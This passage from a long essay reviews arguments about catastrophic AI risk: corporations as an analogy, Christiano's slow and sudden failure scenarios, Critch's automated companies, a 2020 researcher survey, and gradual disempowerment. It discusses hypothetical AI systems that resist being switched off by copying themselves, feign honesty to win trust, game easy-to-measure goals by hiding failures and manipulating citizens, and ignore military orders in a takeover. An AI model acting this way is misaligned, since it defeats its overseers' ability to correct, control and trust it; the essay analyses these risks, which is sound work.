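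Several readers commenting on Slate Star Codex thought this missed the point, because Chiang's real subject is capitalism. That is only partly right, since Chiang also writes that the fears need not reflect a real threat. He argues that superintelligence is such a vague idea that it could as easily be a kindly genie or a mathematician absorbed in obscure theorems. One reader replied that if it could take any of a billion forms, it would be odd to assume that most of them are safe to live with. Another argued that companies that pursue profit are the most likely to build a dangerous AI, so their faults are part of the AI problem.

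### Grace's test

In 2022 Katja Grace turned the comparison into a test of the case for AI catastrophe. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, she restates that case with "corporation" in place of "AI". Shortened, it runs:

1. Companies are goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour pays.
2. Their goals, if fully achieved, would be about as bad for humans as an empty universe. It is hard to specify a goal that includes everything people value, and easy to find one, such as maximising revenue, that is useful for a while and terrible in the end.
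3. Companies are far more capable than individual people, so they will take control of the future from humans, either quickly or by gradually accumulating power.

Applied to companies, the argument for AI risk implies that they will ruin the future. Most people think companies cause real problems but don't think they will end the world. Anyone who accepts the argument for AI but rejects it for companies therefore has to say which step is true only of AI. Grace suggests the difference could be that companies consist of humans, who can rein them in to some extent, or that companies may not be intelligent or coherent enough to be so dangerous. She objects that the original argument doesn't mention any of this. She still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could conclude that it is overwhelmingly likely.

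This is a fair demand, but it doesn't refute the case for AI risk. It shows that we can't predict a catastrophe just from knowing that a system is goal-directed, badly aimed and more capable than a person. People who expect a catastrophe usually have a much more capable system in mind.

Governments may also be a better comparison than companies. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, points out that the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any firm. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them several times. Some have seized enormous power and brought disaster to many people, although none has ruled everyone or lasted forever. Companies might have acquired nuclear weapons too if governments had let them. The reply concludes that it is unclear whether the record of governments supports or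 undermines the case for AI risk. That seems right, because humanity has survived the risks governments created, but partly by luck.

### Where the comparison could fail

Capability is probably the most important difference between corporations and misaligned AI. A company can assign a hundred thousand people to a problem, but each idea still has to occur to one of them, and the company loses much of their effort because employees have their own aims and need managing. These limits keep even a huge company from becoming more powerful than the rest of humanity. Many copies of one AI might think of things no human could and cooperate far better than employees do.

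Grace doubts that a slightly superhuman AI would gain much power, because she thinks most human power comes from knowledge and cooperation built up over generations. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. An AI would also have to outdo people who have AI tools of their own. But she guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating. Her argument is therefore much less reassuring about millions of systems far above human level than about a few systems slightly above it.

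Speed makes any gap in capability harder to correct. Uber had existed for eight years when the European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that it was a taxi service, and Stross notes that taxi drivers can go hungry waiting that long for a ruling. A company that grew by 10% a year would roughly double in size in eight years. If the number of copies of an AI system doubled every year, there would be 256 times as many after the same period.

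Companies also depend on workers and customers, but Alexander expects technology to weaken this protection. Workers can leak documents, refuse orders or strike, but they lose that power if AI can replace them. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) describes a software engineer who has come to dread his colleagues asking why he doesn't just give a hard problem to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which usually solves it within minutes. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, the programmer and lawyer Matthew Butterick worries that AI working exactly as intended would gradually erode liberal democracy by concentrating capital, even while it made people materially better off in the near term.

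The last difference is that a company is easier to shut down. A court can dissolve it or freeze its accounts, and its directors can go to prison. Companies also often fail on their own. Stross puts the lifespan of a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, at 60 years in the 1950s and less than 20 today. The AI that worries researchers would foresee an attempt to switch it off and try to prevent it, perhaps by copying itself elsewhere. Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it has stopped running. Chiang regards the assumption that AI would resist as libertarian bravado projected onto a machine, but this reason applies whatever its makers' politics.

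The power to close a company doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Governments could have shut down the cigarette makers decades ago.

### The harm on record

The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, including about 1.6 million non-smokers exposed to second-hand smoke. That is well above the one million deaths that some surveys of AI risk use as a threshold. Tobacco also shows that a company's dependence on its customers can do little to protect them, since smokers typically buy tobacco for decades before they die.

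Competition is responsible for only part of this toll. Cigarette companies advertised to win customers, and in 2006 an American federal court found that the largest of them had deceived the public about the dangers of smoking for decades. But nicotine is addictive whoever sells it. China's state tobacco monopoly makes more than 40% of the world's cigarettes, and the government that owns it collects the taxes and profits. The deaths due to competition are those that a well-regulated market or a public monopoly would have prevented, and nobody knows how many there are. If good regulation from the start would have prevented a third of the deaths, weakly regulated competition now causes about 2.3 million deaths a year, or 700,000 if it would have prevented a tenth.

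Road deaths are even harder to blame on markets. Stross describes the car, oil, road-building and insurance industries as a single system that kills about 1.25 million people a year as a side effect of selling cars. The World Health Organization's more recent estimate is 1.19 million for 2021. But any society that drives will have crashes, and about nine in ten of these deaths happen in low- and middle-income countries, where roads and enforcement are often poor. Stross himself credits regulation with making cars much safer than they were in the 1950s, when seat belts weren't standard. The deaths one can fairly attribute to competition are those that occurred because manufacturers resisted or delayed safety measures they could have afforded.

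The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 is the worst disaster of central planning. Estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million to more than 50 million, and many are close to 30 million. The state had forced farmers into communes and set unrealistic harvest targets. Local officials reported enormous crops that didn't exist, and the state took grain on the basis of those reports and kept exporting food while villagers starved. Although the state had abolished most market competition, the officials were in a multipolar trap, because one who reported the truth risked punishment while his neighbours won praise for exaggerating.

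| | Deaths per year | Yearly deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco, worldwide | 7 million | about 85 |
| Road crashes, worldwide (2021) | 1.19 million | about 15 |
| Chinese famine, if 30 million died in three years | 10 million | about 1,500 (in China) |

At the current rate, tobacco takes a little over four years to kill as many people as the famine did. The famine was much more intense, and many of its victims were small children, whereas smokers lose about ten years of life on average. The famine was as much a failure of dictatorship as of planning. India also had five-year plans, but it had elections and a fairly free press, and it had no famine on this scale after independence.

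A fair account has to include the benefits of markets. The World Bank credits China with lifting close to 800 million people out of extreme poverty in the four decades after its market reforms began in the late 1970s. Global life expectancy rose from roughly 32 years in 1900 to about 73 today. Wealth from markets paid for much of this, but public health also deserves a large share of the credit. Chinese life expectancy rose from around 40 in 1950 to the mid-60s by 1980, mostly before the reforms, because of vaccination, sanitation and basic medical care.

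Both markets and planners have caused enormous numbers of deaths, but they have so far destroyed almost none of the long-run future, because societies recovered or could still change course. This record is weak evidence about unchecked competition, since laws limited even the tobacco and car industries to some extent. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which would not need to leave anyone able to recover.

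### Would a planned economy race too?

If companies are a danger in themselves and are also the main builders of AI, capitalism might be the root of both problems. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued something close to this in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), a cover story for a socialist magazine, which summed up the conflict as capitalism against humanity. He describes companies that rush to make AI as powerful as possible without a workable plan for understanding it, and that cut corners on safety to win market share. Yann LeCun, who then ran AI at Meta, had given the reassurance that "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." The history of the cigarette is a reason to doubt that, because companies made and sold cigarettes even though they were dangerous.

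One reader objected that the Soviet Union wasn't capitalist but still built nuclear and biological weapons. In 1980 it spent a larger share of its economy on research and development than the United States did. It was also no more careful. Anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. China's government sets many of the country's priorities for AI and directs or provides some of the investment, for security and national power as well as growth. The reader saw no reason to expect a government without markets to be less interested in AI.

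Another reader thought capitalism still affects how fast AI develops. Advanced AI requires huge numbers of computer chips, and under capitalism whoever buys them keeps the returns. A central planner could decide to spend 20% of national income on chips, but the officials would gain little more than anyone else. The first reader accepted that capitalism probably speeds AI up, but didn't think the effect was large enough to make the economic system the main way to think about existential risk.

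Lovely replied that he was describing the world as it is and making few claims about what a socialist world would do. The philosopher David Chalmers had told him in an interview that socialist societies would also face strong pressure to build human-level AI. But Lovely thought firms had a particular reason to hurry. A firm that replaces its workers with AI keeps the savings, while the risk of extinction falls on everyone. A government might gain growth and military strength from AI, but it also has to worry about stability and public support, so it is more likely to pay for safety.

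Lovely's argument is convincing about commercial AI but much less so about weapons. The Soviet leadership also had to think about stability, yet it joined the nuclear arms race because it feared its rival. Rivalry between states can therefore produce a race under either economic system, though markets probably make it faster. According to Jacobin's review of *Obsolete*, Lovely's later book, managing the risks will mean taking on the concentrated power of the AI industry. Laws that made companies pay for the risks they create could slow the commercial race, but the military race would continue until the rival states agreed to limit it.

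## Slow and sudden failure: Paul Christiano's two scenarios and a survey of researchers

A court can still dissolve a harmful company, so the comparison with companies doesn't explain how people would lose control of AI systems. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then working at OpenAI, described two ways it could happen. In part 1, human influence fades slowly while life seems to be improving. In part 2, systems that have learned to seek influence suddenly stop cooperating. Christiano assumed that society would already be using AI widely, and doubted the popular picture of a single malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise. Misaligned AI causes both failures, but competition makes the slow one harder to stop.

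### Part 1: getting what you measure

Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A political campaign can test a hundred messages to see which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't test in the same way whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning widens the gap between how well people can pursue these two kinds of goals, because it can try far more strategies than they can.

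One of Christiano's examples is the difference between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. To use invented numbers, suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 600 of them. Better patrols would prevent 100 burglaries and cut reports to 540. A reporting form so tedious that only 40% of victims finish it would cut reports to 400 without preventing any burglaries. If the police reward an AI system for reducing reported crime, it will choose the form. Christiano expects such systems to eventually hide police failures, suppress complaints and manipulate citizens.

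Christiano thinks people would notice the early cases and correct them, perhaps by surveying victims, and that this would work for a while. But the corrections would become too complicated for people to design, so people would hand that job to AI systems too, and judge those systems by something else that is easy to measure. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

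There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would get richer for a time, and experts could reasonably argue about whether the AI systems' goals were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Eventually, human values would be only one of many forces in the world, and not a strong one. "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) develops a similar idea.

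### Part 2: systems that seek influence

Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well. A system that wants influence and understands its situation will score well, because doing its job is a good way to get people to trust it with more. Developers can't use the score alone to tell it apart from a system that simply wants to do the job.

Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. They might be common, because many different goals give a system a reason to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, and it might acquire roughly the right goals before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He thought it very plausible that influence-seekers would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that they would appear almost every time even if developers tried very hard to prevent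 it.

Testing might not remove them. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. Once AI systems can outthink human inspectors, the inspectors have to be AI systems too, and developers have the same problem with those.

As long as people could recover from a failure, an influence-seeking system would do best by behaving well. That would change once society depended so heavily on automation that it couldn't survive many systems failing together. Christiano expected the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would misbehave, the disruption would put others in conditions unlike those they were trained in, and the failures would spread.

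The failure could also happen quietly. In one of Christiano's examples, military leaders give an order to largely automated forces and find that the forces ignore it. The leaders panic and try to regain control, but their response depends on similar systems and fails in the same way.

Christiano calls the result of part 2 "much worse" than the world of part 1. He also thinks part 1 could turn into part 2 if influence-seekers became established while human control was fading. In the discussion after the essay, he accepted that the slow stage might last only about a year before AI systems took over by force, because technology would be advancing so fast by then. One critic thought the slow stage was unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to correct the rest, while people who could no longer do so would go on to lose almost everything. If so, part 1 describes an early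 stage of a takeover more than a milder alternative to one.

### Critch's automated companies

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story in which competition between companies plays a much larger role. Companies buy software that advises managers and find that it can do most of the managers' work. Those that automate make deals faster, so the others have to follow. Automated mines, builders, factories and utilities begin trading with one another, until together they can run without anyone else. They replace their workers, giving them generous retirement packages, and sell goods so cheaply that nobody can prove in court that consumers have been harmed.

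By the time people are certain that the companies are not acting in human interests, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, and humanity dies out.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up, but the ending stays the same. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning it continues whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If you distract one person, the rest keep walking and that person catches up. He therefore thinks correcting one company or AI system would not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the pressure to compete. Competition traps Alexander's fish farmers in a similar way.

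Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that a race of this kind, between two or more cultures, would cause human extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world. These estimates compare the two dangers directly, but cover only their likelihood.

### Competition or misaligned systems?

Christiano replied by asking why the shareholders in this story end up with nothing. An aligned company would automate, trade and invest as hard as its rivals, but it would use the proceeds as its owners wished. Its automated chief executive would warn the board about what was coming. Competition explains why the companies produce so much, but not why people stop receiving any of it. Christiano concluded that the individual systems must be misaligned in the ordinary sense.

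Critch answered that the boards would tell their automated chief executives to stop checking in with them, because the meetings slowed the company down. Each board would want the others to stop doing this, but they would fail to agree on it. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and each such decision would reduce it slightly. To Christiano, a system that keeps its owners content while drifting from what they want is a standard example of misalignment.

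They also disagreed about how far a competitor would fall behind by looking after people. Christiano imagined an economy in which the average saver reinvests 99% of their income and one group reinvests only 95%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the group's share would have fallen by about half. That looks too pessimistic, because if wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, the group's share falls by only about a third. Critch agreed that the long-run disadvantage was tiny, but thought ruthless organisations could gain an early lead and others would then copy them. He didn't explain clearly why they would get ahead of organisations that invested just as hard to serve human ends.

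Another participant in the discussion argued that governments would step in. The United States, its allies and China control a large part of the world economy, and they regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn the leaders of these countries that they were about to die. He thought reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk. But he also considered competition the main reason anyone would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

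Christiano's argument about the automated companies is stronger. Critch himself writes that the companies' true objectives came from training that rewarded productive business practices, so developers got what they measured. Another of Critch's stories supports his position better. Two countries build automatic systems that detect an attack and retaliate with full force, and one system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Neither system needs to have the wrong goal. Better sensors would make the accident less likely, but the countries would still be threatening to annihilate each other.

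Critch and Christiano mostly disagree about what would cause extinction, which would be equally bad whichever of them is right. Their disagreement matters for deciding whether an additional researcher should work on alignment or on helping companies and countries cooperate. By the end of the exchange they had moved closer together, with Critch describing the problem as a failure to cooperate on alignment and Christiano saying that they broadly agreed.

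### A survey of researchers

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 people working on AI safety and governance to find out which of these futures they considered most likely. They received 75 responses and published the results in 2021. They asked respondents to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other".

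| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little of what people value. |
| Part 2 of Christiano's essay | Several AI systems seek influence and then fail catastrophically. Humans die out or permanently lose all influence. |
| Part 1 of Christiano's essay | AI systems pursue easy-to-measure goals, and humans permanently lose some influence. |
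| War | Developments in AI worsen a war between humans, which causes the catastrophe. |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI in a way that causes the catastrophe. |

The median answer for each named scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. The three scenarios with misaligned AI had a combined median of 50%, more than the sum of their separate medians. This can happen when people disagree. If three researchers each gave 50% to a different one of these scenarios and nothing to the other two, the median for each scenario would be zero, but the median total would be 50%.

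Although the medians were similar, respondents disagreed a great deal about how likely each scenario was. Almost all of them (96%) gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less, yet every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

The survey also found that 69% of the researchers had lowered their estimate for a sudden takeover by one system since their first year in the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett warned that these researchers might have come to expect some other catastrophe to happen first, rather than finding a sudden takeover less plausible.

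Respondents had little confidence in their answers. The median was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die). The survey report also acknowledged that the scenarios were not clearly separate. A war, for example, could give influence-seeking systems their opportunity. The definition of part 1 excluded cases in which part 2 or "Superintelligence" also occurred, so someone who expected slow failure to end in sudden failure had to count it under part 2. The researchers who ran the survey said they would do many things differently if they repeated it.

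Most of the respondents came from organisations concerned with AI risk, and they answered more than two years before ChatGPT was released. Nobody seems to have surveyed a similar group on the same question since, so these results are best read as a record of what such researchers thought in 2020.

### Why the survey doesn't rank severity

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked which catastrophe had happened, but not how bad each one would be. By their definitions, humans lose "some" influence in part 1 (slow failure), but in part 2 (sudden failure) they lose all of it or die out. Two scenarios with the same probability could therefore have very different expected losses. Suppose a respondent gave each scenario 12% and believed slow failure would destroy 30% of the future's value and sudden failure 90%. The expected loss from sudden failure would then be three times that from slow failure.

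Severity could still have affected the answers indirectly, because respondents had to assume that the outcome was an existential catastrophe. A researcher who was almost certain that people would lose some influence to AI, but expected the loss to be mild, would have to give part 1 a low probability because a mild loss wouldn't qualify. A low answer could therefore mean that the respondent thought slow failure was unlikely, or that they thought it wouldn't be bad enough to count.

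### Christiano's own probabilities

Christiano told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, that he often thinks of severity as the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost. He guessed that a failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. In 2023 he published separate probabilities for three outcomes that people often confuse:

- AI takeover: 22%.
- Most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete: 20%.
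- Humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same ten years: 46%.

These figures overlap, so adding them would count some futures two or three times. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces the smaller figures behind them, which readers can use to work out four separate outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability | Part of the 22% (takeover) | Part of the 20% (most die) | Part of the 46% (damaged future) |
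|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die | 11% | yes | yes | yes |
| AI takes over and most people survive the ten years | 11% | yes | no | yes |
| Most people die without a takeover, for example in a war | 9% | no | yes | yes |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% | no | no | yes |

Within the 22% for takeover, Christiano gave 15% to AI systems that humans build and 7% to systems that AI builds later. More than half of the 46% involves no takeover. That share can't all be attributed to competition, because the last row includes people driving themselves crazy, making unwise commitments or creating a permanent dystopia. Competition could also contribute to the takeovers.

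The 9% for other mass deaths belongs in the last column only if the survivors could never rebuild. Christiano assumed that most people dying in this way was about as likely as extinction, and later admitted that this was imprecise. Another researcher with similar takeover estimates thought lasting damage without a takeover was less likely because the world is robust.

Christiano warned that his numbers were best guesses, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next. Only one was related to his job, his 15% estimate of the chance that AI systems built by humans take over, and he advised people not to defer even to that.

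The 46% also counts every irreversible outcome equally, whether it destroys the whole future or only a large part of it. Christiano's earlier guess suggests roughly how severe he expected takeover to be. If a 22% chance of takeover makes the future 10% to 20% worse in expectation, the average takeover destroys about 45% to 90% of the future's value. But he made the two estimates more than a year apart and may have changed his mind in between.

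## Gradual disempowerment: losing influence without a takeover

Christiano put a 15% chance on humanity ruining its prospects without an AI takeover or mass deaths. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this could happen. As AI becomes cheaper and better than people at almost every task, companies, governments and audiences stop needing people, and people lose their influence over all three. No AI system has to seize power or disobey its users. The paper extends the slow half of Christiano's essay, and Critch's story of automated companies, to all of society. Competition is the main cause, because anyone who keeps people in charge falls behind those who don't.

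### Why institutions serve people

Economies, states and cultures mostly provide things people want, though far from perfectly. Kulveit and colleagues think this is partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work, thought and consent, so whoever runs them has a reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content. Kulveit and colleagues suspect this dependence matters more than voting, and that it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

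In the economy, people earn money by working and spend it on what they want, and their spending determines what companies produce. Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other jobs. If AI can do the other jobs too, wages largely disappear, and companies lose their reason to make what people want, as Alexander feared. Competition pushes firms to automate, and so do taxes and safety rules that apply to human workers but not to software. The decline can begin before AI is good enough to do these jobs. Students who expect AI to take over accountancy won't train as accountants, and firms that can't find accountants will buy AI.

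States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments built schools partly to get skilled workers, and extended political rights partly to get willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems generated most of the tax revenue and did most of the policing, a government could neglect or mistreat its citizens with far fewer consequences for itself. Surveillance might also let the government stop protests before they began. Kulveit and colleagues' best evidence comes from "rentier states", which live mainly on oil or similar revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

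Ideas and customs have so far needed people to pass them on, which limits how harmful they can be. An ideology that told its followers to stop eating would die out with them. That limit would disappear if AI systems wrote, spread and consumed most of a culture. Kulveit and colleagues cite an early case, "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and another company's model took on the same persona after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a cultural pattern can spread through machines, but it is weak evidence that people will lose control of culture, since Sydney became famous only because people found it strange.

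### How each decline speeds up the others

A failing institution can corrupt a healthy one that might otherwise correct it, as when a harmful industry corrupts the government that could regulate it. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape laws and public attitudes, and AI companies already have a financial reason to oppose some regulation.

Even a successful correction can do harm later, which Kulveit and colleagues call a "shifted burden". Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. This solves the economic problem, but the government no longer depends on its citizens for revenue, and they now depend on it for food and rent. If the government also controlled the media to protect people from manipulative AI content, it would gain power over what they know. Giving voters more direct control would restrain the government but also make it easier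 for anyone who can manipulate voters to steer it.

These arguments show that the declines can reinforce each other, but not that they would end in a total loss of influence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that automation reduces people's economic influence by 10 points. Each economic loss causes a political loss half its size, and each political loss causes a further economic loss half its size. The economic losses would be 10, 2.5, 0.6 and so on, adding up to about 13 points. If each loss caused an equal or larger one, the losses would continue until people had no influence left. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth. One critic in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims for much the same reason.

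Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI use would mostly be stopgaps unless countries coordinate, because a country that held back alone would fall behind. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

### An invented example: tenfold growth with lower wages

Suppose AI multiplies a country's output by ten while the share that goes to wages falls from 60% to 5%. Total wages fall from 60% to 50% of the original output (5% × 10). Although the country is ten times as rich, people who live entirely on wages lose a sixth of their income on average.

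Whether people in general become poorer depends on who receives the rest. According to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), the wealthiest 1% of Americans own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. The table assumes that all capital is as concentrated as these shares and that the poorer half earn a fifth of all wages. The original output is set to 100.

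| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 50 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 950 |
| Capital income of the richest 1% | 21.6 | 513 |
| Total income of the poorer half | 12.4 | 19.5 |
| Poorer half's share of all income | 12.4% | about 2% |

The poorer half are 57% richer on average, because the 1% of capital they own now pays nearly as much as their wages. But their share of the country's income has fallen by more than four-fifths, which reduces their influence over what the economy produces. Those who own no capital are worse off than before.

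Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment", in which people keep or increase their wealth but lose influence. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs. That could happen in the same example if AI companies outbid people for land and energy. If the poorer half spend half their income on housing, food and heating, and those prices triple, their living costs would double. A 57% rise in income wouldn't cover the increase.

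Taxes could easily prevent this. A tax of just over 1% on income from capital would replace all the lost wages. A 20% tax, shared equally among everyone, would raise the poorer half's income to about 113, nine times what it was. Automation on this scale would make it very cheap to keep everybody comfortable. But their comfort would depend on whoever controls the capital and the government being willing to keep paying.

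### Would owners keep their capital?

In their essay, Trammell and Patel reinterpret the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands, so as the rich accumulated hammers, the return on each one fell and wages rose. But robots that need no workers stay useful as they multiply. Once machines can do everything, or produce close substitutes for what they can't do, the share of income that goes to capital should rise towards 100%. In rich countries that share has historically been between 20% and 40%. It recently reached 44% in American business outside farming, though that doesn't by itself show that AI is replacing workers.

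Many people would start with almost no wealth. About a quarter of Americans have none or are in debt, and poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, which robots don't make more productive. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to import machines for underused workers to operate.

Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep, globally coordinated tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. A country that imposed one alone would lose its investors, since robot factories could go anywhere. They calculate that if investors earned 5% a year and moved only their new investment abroad, they would have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after around a decade. At 100% a year, this would take one year. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) notes that their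 essay combines several separate issues, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax, and the forecast could be wrong about any of them.

In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, a co-author of the disempowerment paper objected that AI systems would probably end up owning the capital and that the human share would fall to roughly zero. The commenter argued that rapid change creates new kinds of capital, and that AI systems would be better than people at spotting which ones will be valuable. The comment relied on an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who gives the example of the English landed aristocracy, which had most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs.

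The example of the aristocracy supports relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment, because many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations after they had stopped running the country. They also lost power to people who could legally own factories, which AI systems can't do today. But an AI that managed a fund for owners who couldn't understand its decisions would have much of an owner's power without the legal title.

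### The intelligence curse

Countries with a lot of oil or minerals often do less for their ordinary citizens than countries with more varied economies. Economists call this the "resource curse". In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect AI to have the same effect everywhere, because governments and companies that get their income from AI will gain nothing by educating people, employing them or supporting them when they are out of work.

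Drago and Laine expect AI to affect young office workers first. If an AI system does a junior analyst's work for $10,000 a year, most firms will stop hiring analysts before they fire any, and will replace more senior staff as the systems improve. Drago and Laine quote Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Epoch AI article on subsistence wages. He guessed that there was about a one in three chance of human wages falling below subsistence by 2045, and two in three by 2125.

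The best outcome Drago and Laine describe resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well on the income from a shared resource but nobody without capital can change anything important. In a worse one, the people who owned the most when AI replaced labour become a permanent aristocracy. In the worst, the pursuit of money and power gradually favours AI over people until humanity is extinct. Drago and Laine doubt that governments would redistribute enough to prevent the aristocracy, citing *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which concludes that only total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics have ever reduced it greatly. They also think that few countries would pay an income to foreigners.

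Drago and Laine see the immediate danger as a few people no longer needing the rest. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that those few would lose control themselves, because they would rely on AI systems for decisions they couldn't follow. Spreading ownership of AI and access to it, as Drago and Laine recommend, would help more with concentrated power than with a loss of control by everyone.

### Would voters keep control?

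Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive full automation. Redistribution would become easier in some ways, since governments would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. They suggest that people no longer needed for production could still have power if they could cause enough destruction, for instance with biological weapons. They would want political rules that gave people a say without worldwide devastation.

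The co-author who commented on the essay answered that such weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that they would also give that state a reason to reduce or confine its population. This is convincing because a government facing such a threat from its citizens would probably try to remove it.

Ordinary politics gives better grounds for hope. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it stayed one after the oil money arrived. Rich countries also pay pensions to millions of people who have stopped working, largely because they vote. But in all these countries human officials still count the votes, and human soldiers and police could refuse to help a leader who ignored the result. These cases are weak evidence about a country that has automated its army, police and office work.

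### Collapse, drift and resistance

The literature usually treats existential catastrophes as single events. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the "decisive" view and contrasts it with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this with climate change, where individually minor emissions add up to a major harm. Her scenario for 2040 describes problems that make one another harder to deal with: fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories can make dangerous pathogens, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

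*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts this kind of collapse and gradual disempowerment in one category, but they can end very differently. In Kasirzadeh's scenario society breaks down, while the society that Kulveit and colleagues fear might have low crime, efficient services and rapid growth but stop taking account of people. That would be harder to notice than a breakdown, and there might be no crisis to unite people against it.

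*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises both accounts for leaving out opposition and considering only feedback that makes things worse. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of losing work to AI could likewise lead people to organise long before most of them had lost their jobs. The result might be regulation, conflict or a different path in each country. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response on the Alignment Forum, similarly asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge, whereas a takeover or coup might become obvious only when it was too late to stop.

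Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and governments to use AI to predict unrest. Who is right probably depends on timing. Workers can strike effectively while employers still need most of them, and voters can restrain a government while people still staff its police. If automation visibly hurts many people while they still have this power, they will probably react strongly. A long period of rising incomes would be more dangerous, because people might lose their bargaining power before they had any reason to use it.

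### Would aligned AI prevent it?

If AI systems did what their users wanted, it seems people could just ask them how to stay in control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and suggests that not handing decisions to aligned AI might be a grave mistake. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a better decision-maker acting on their behalf could increase their control over what happens to them.

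But honest advice may not be enough. It wouldn't have made a filter cheaper for the fish farmers, and it wouldn't stop a company's rivals from automating.

Good AI advisers might still negotiate the agreement that people couldn't. In an exchange about *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a co-author accepted that this was uncertain and said it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. If several small states in an arms race each had an AI diplomat, he said, the diplomats might find a settlement, or they might compete to make threats they couldn't take back. States with weaker diplomats might also refuse any complicated deal for fear of losing power under it later.

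How well alignment protects against gradual disempowerment depends on what "aligned" means. An AI that serves its owner would strengthen the people who own the most AI. One that looked after humanity as a whole would be a much better safeguard, but companies and governments would have less reason to build it. Alignment in the ordinary sense, where an AI serves its owner, would therefore remove many of the ways a takeover could happen but leave much of the competitive pressure in place.

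### A catastrophe or a comfortable life?

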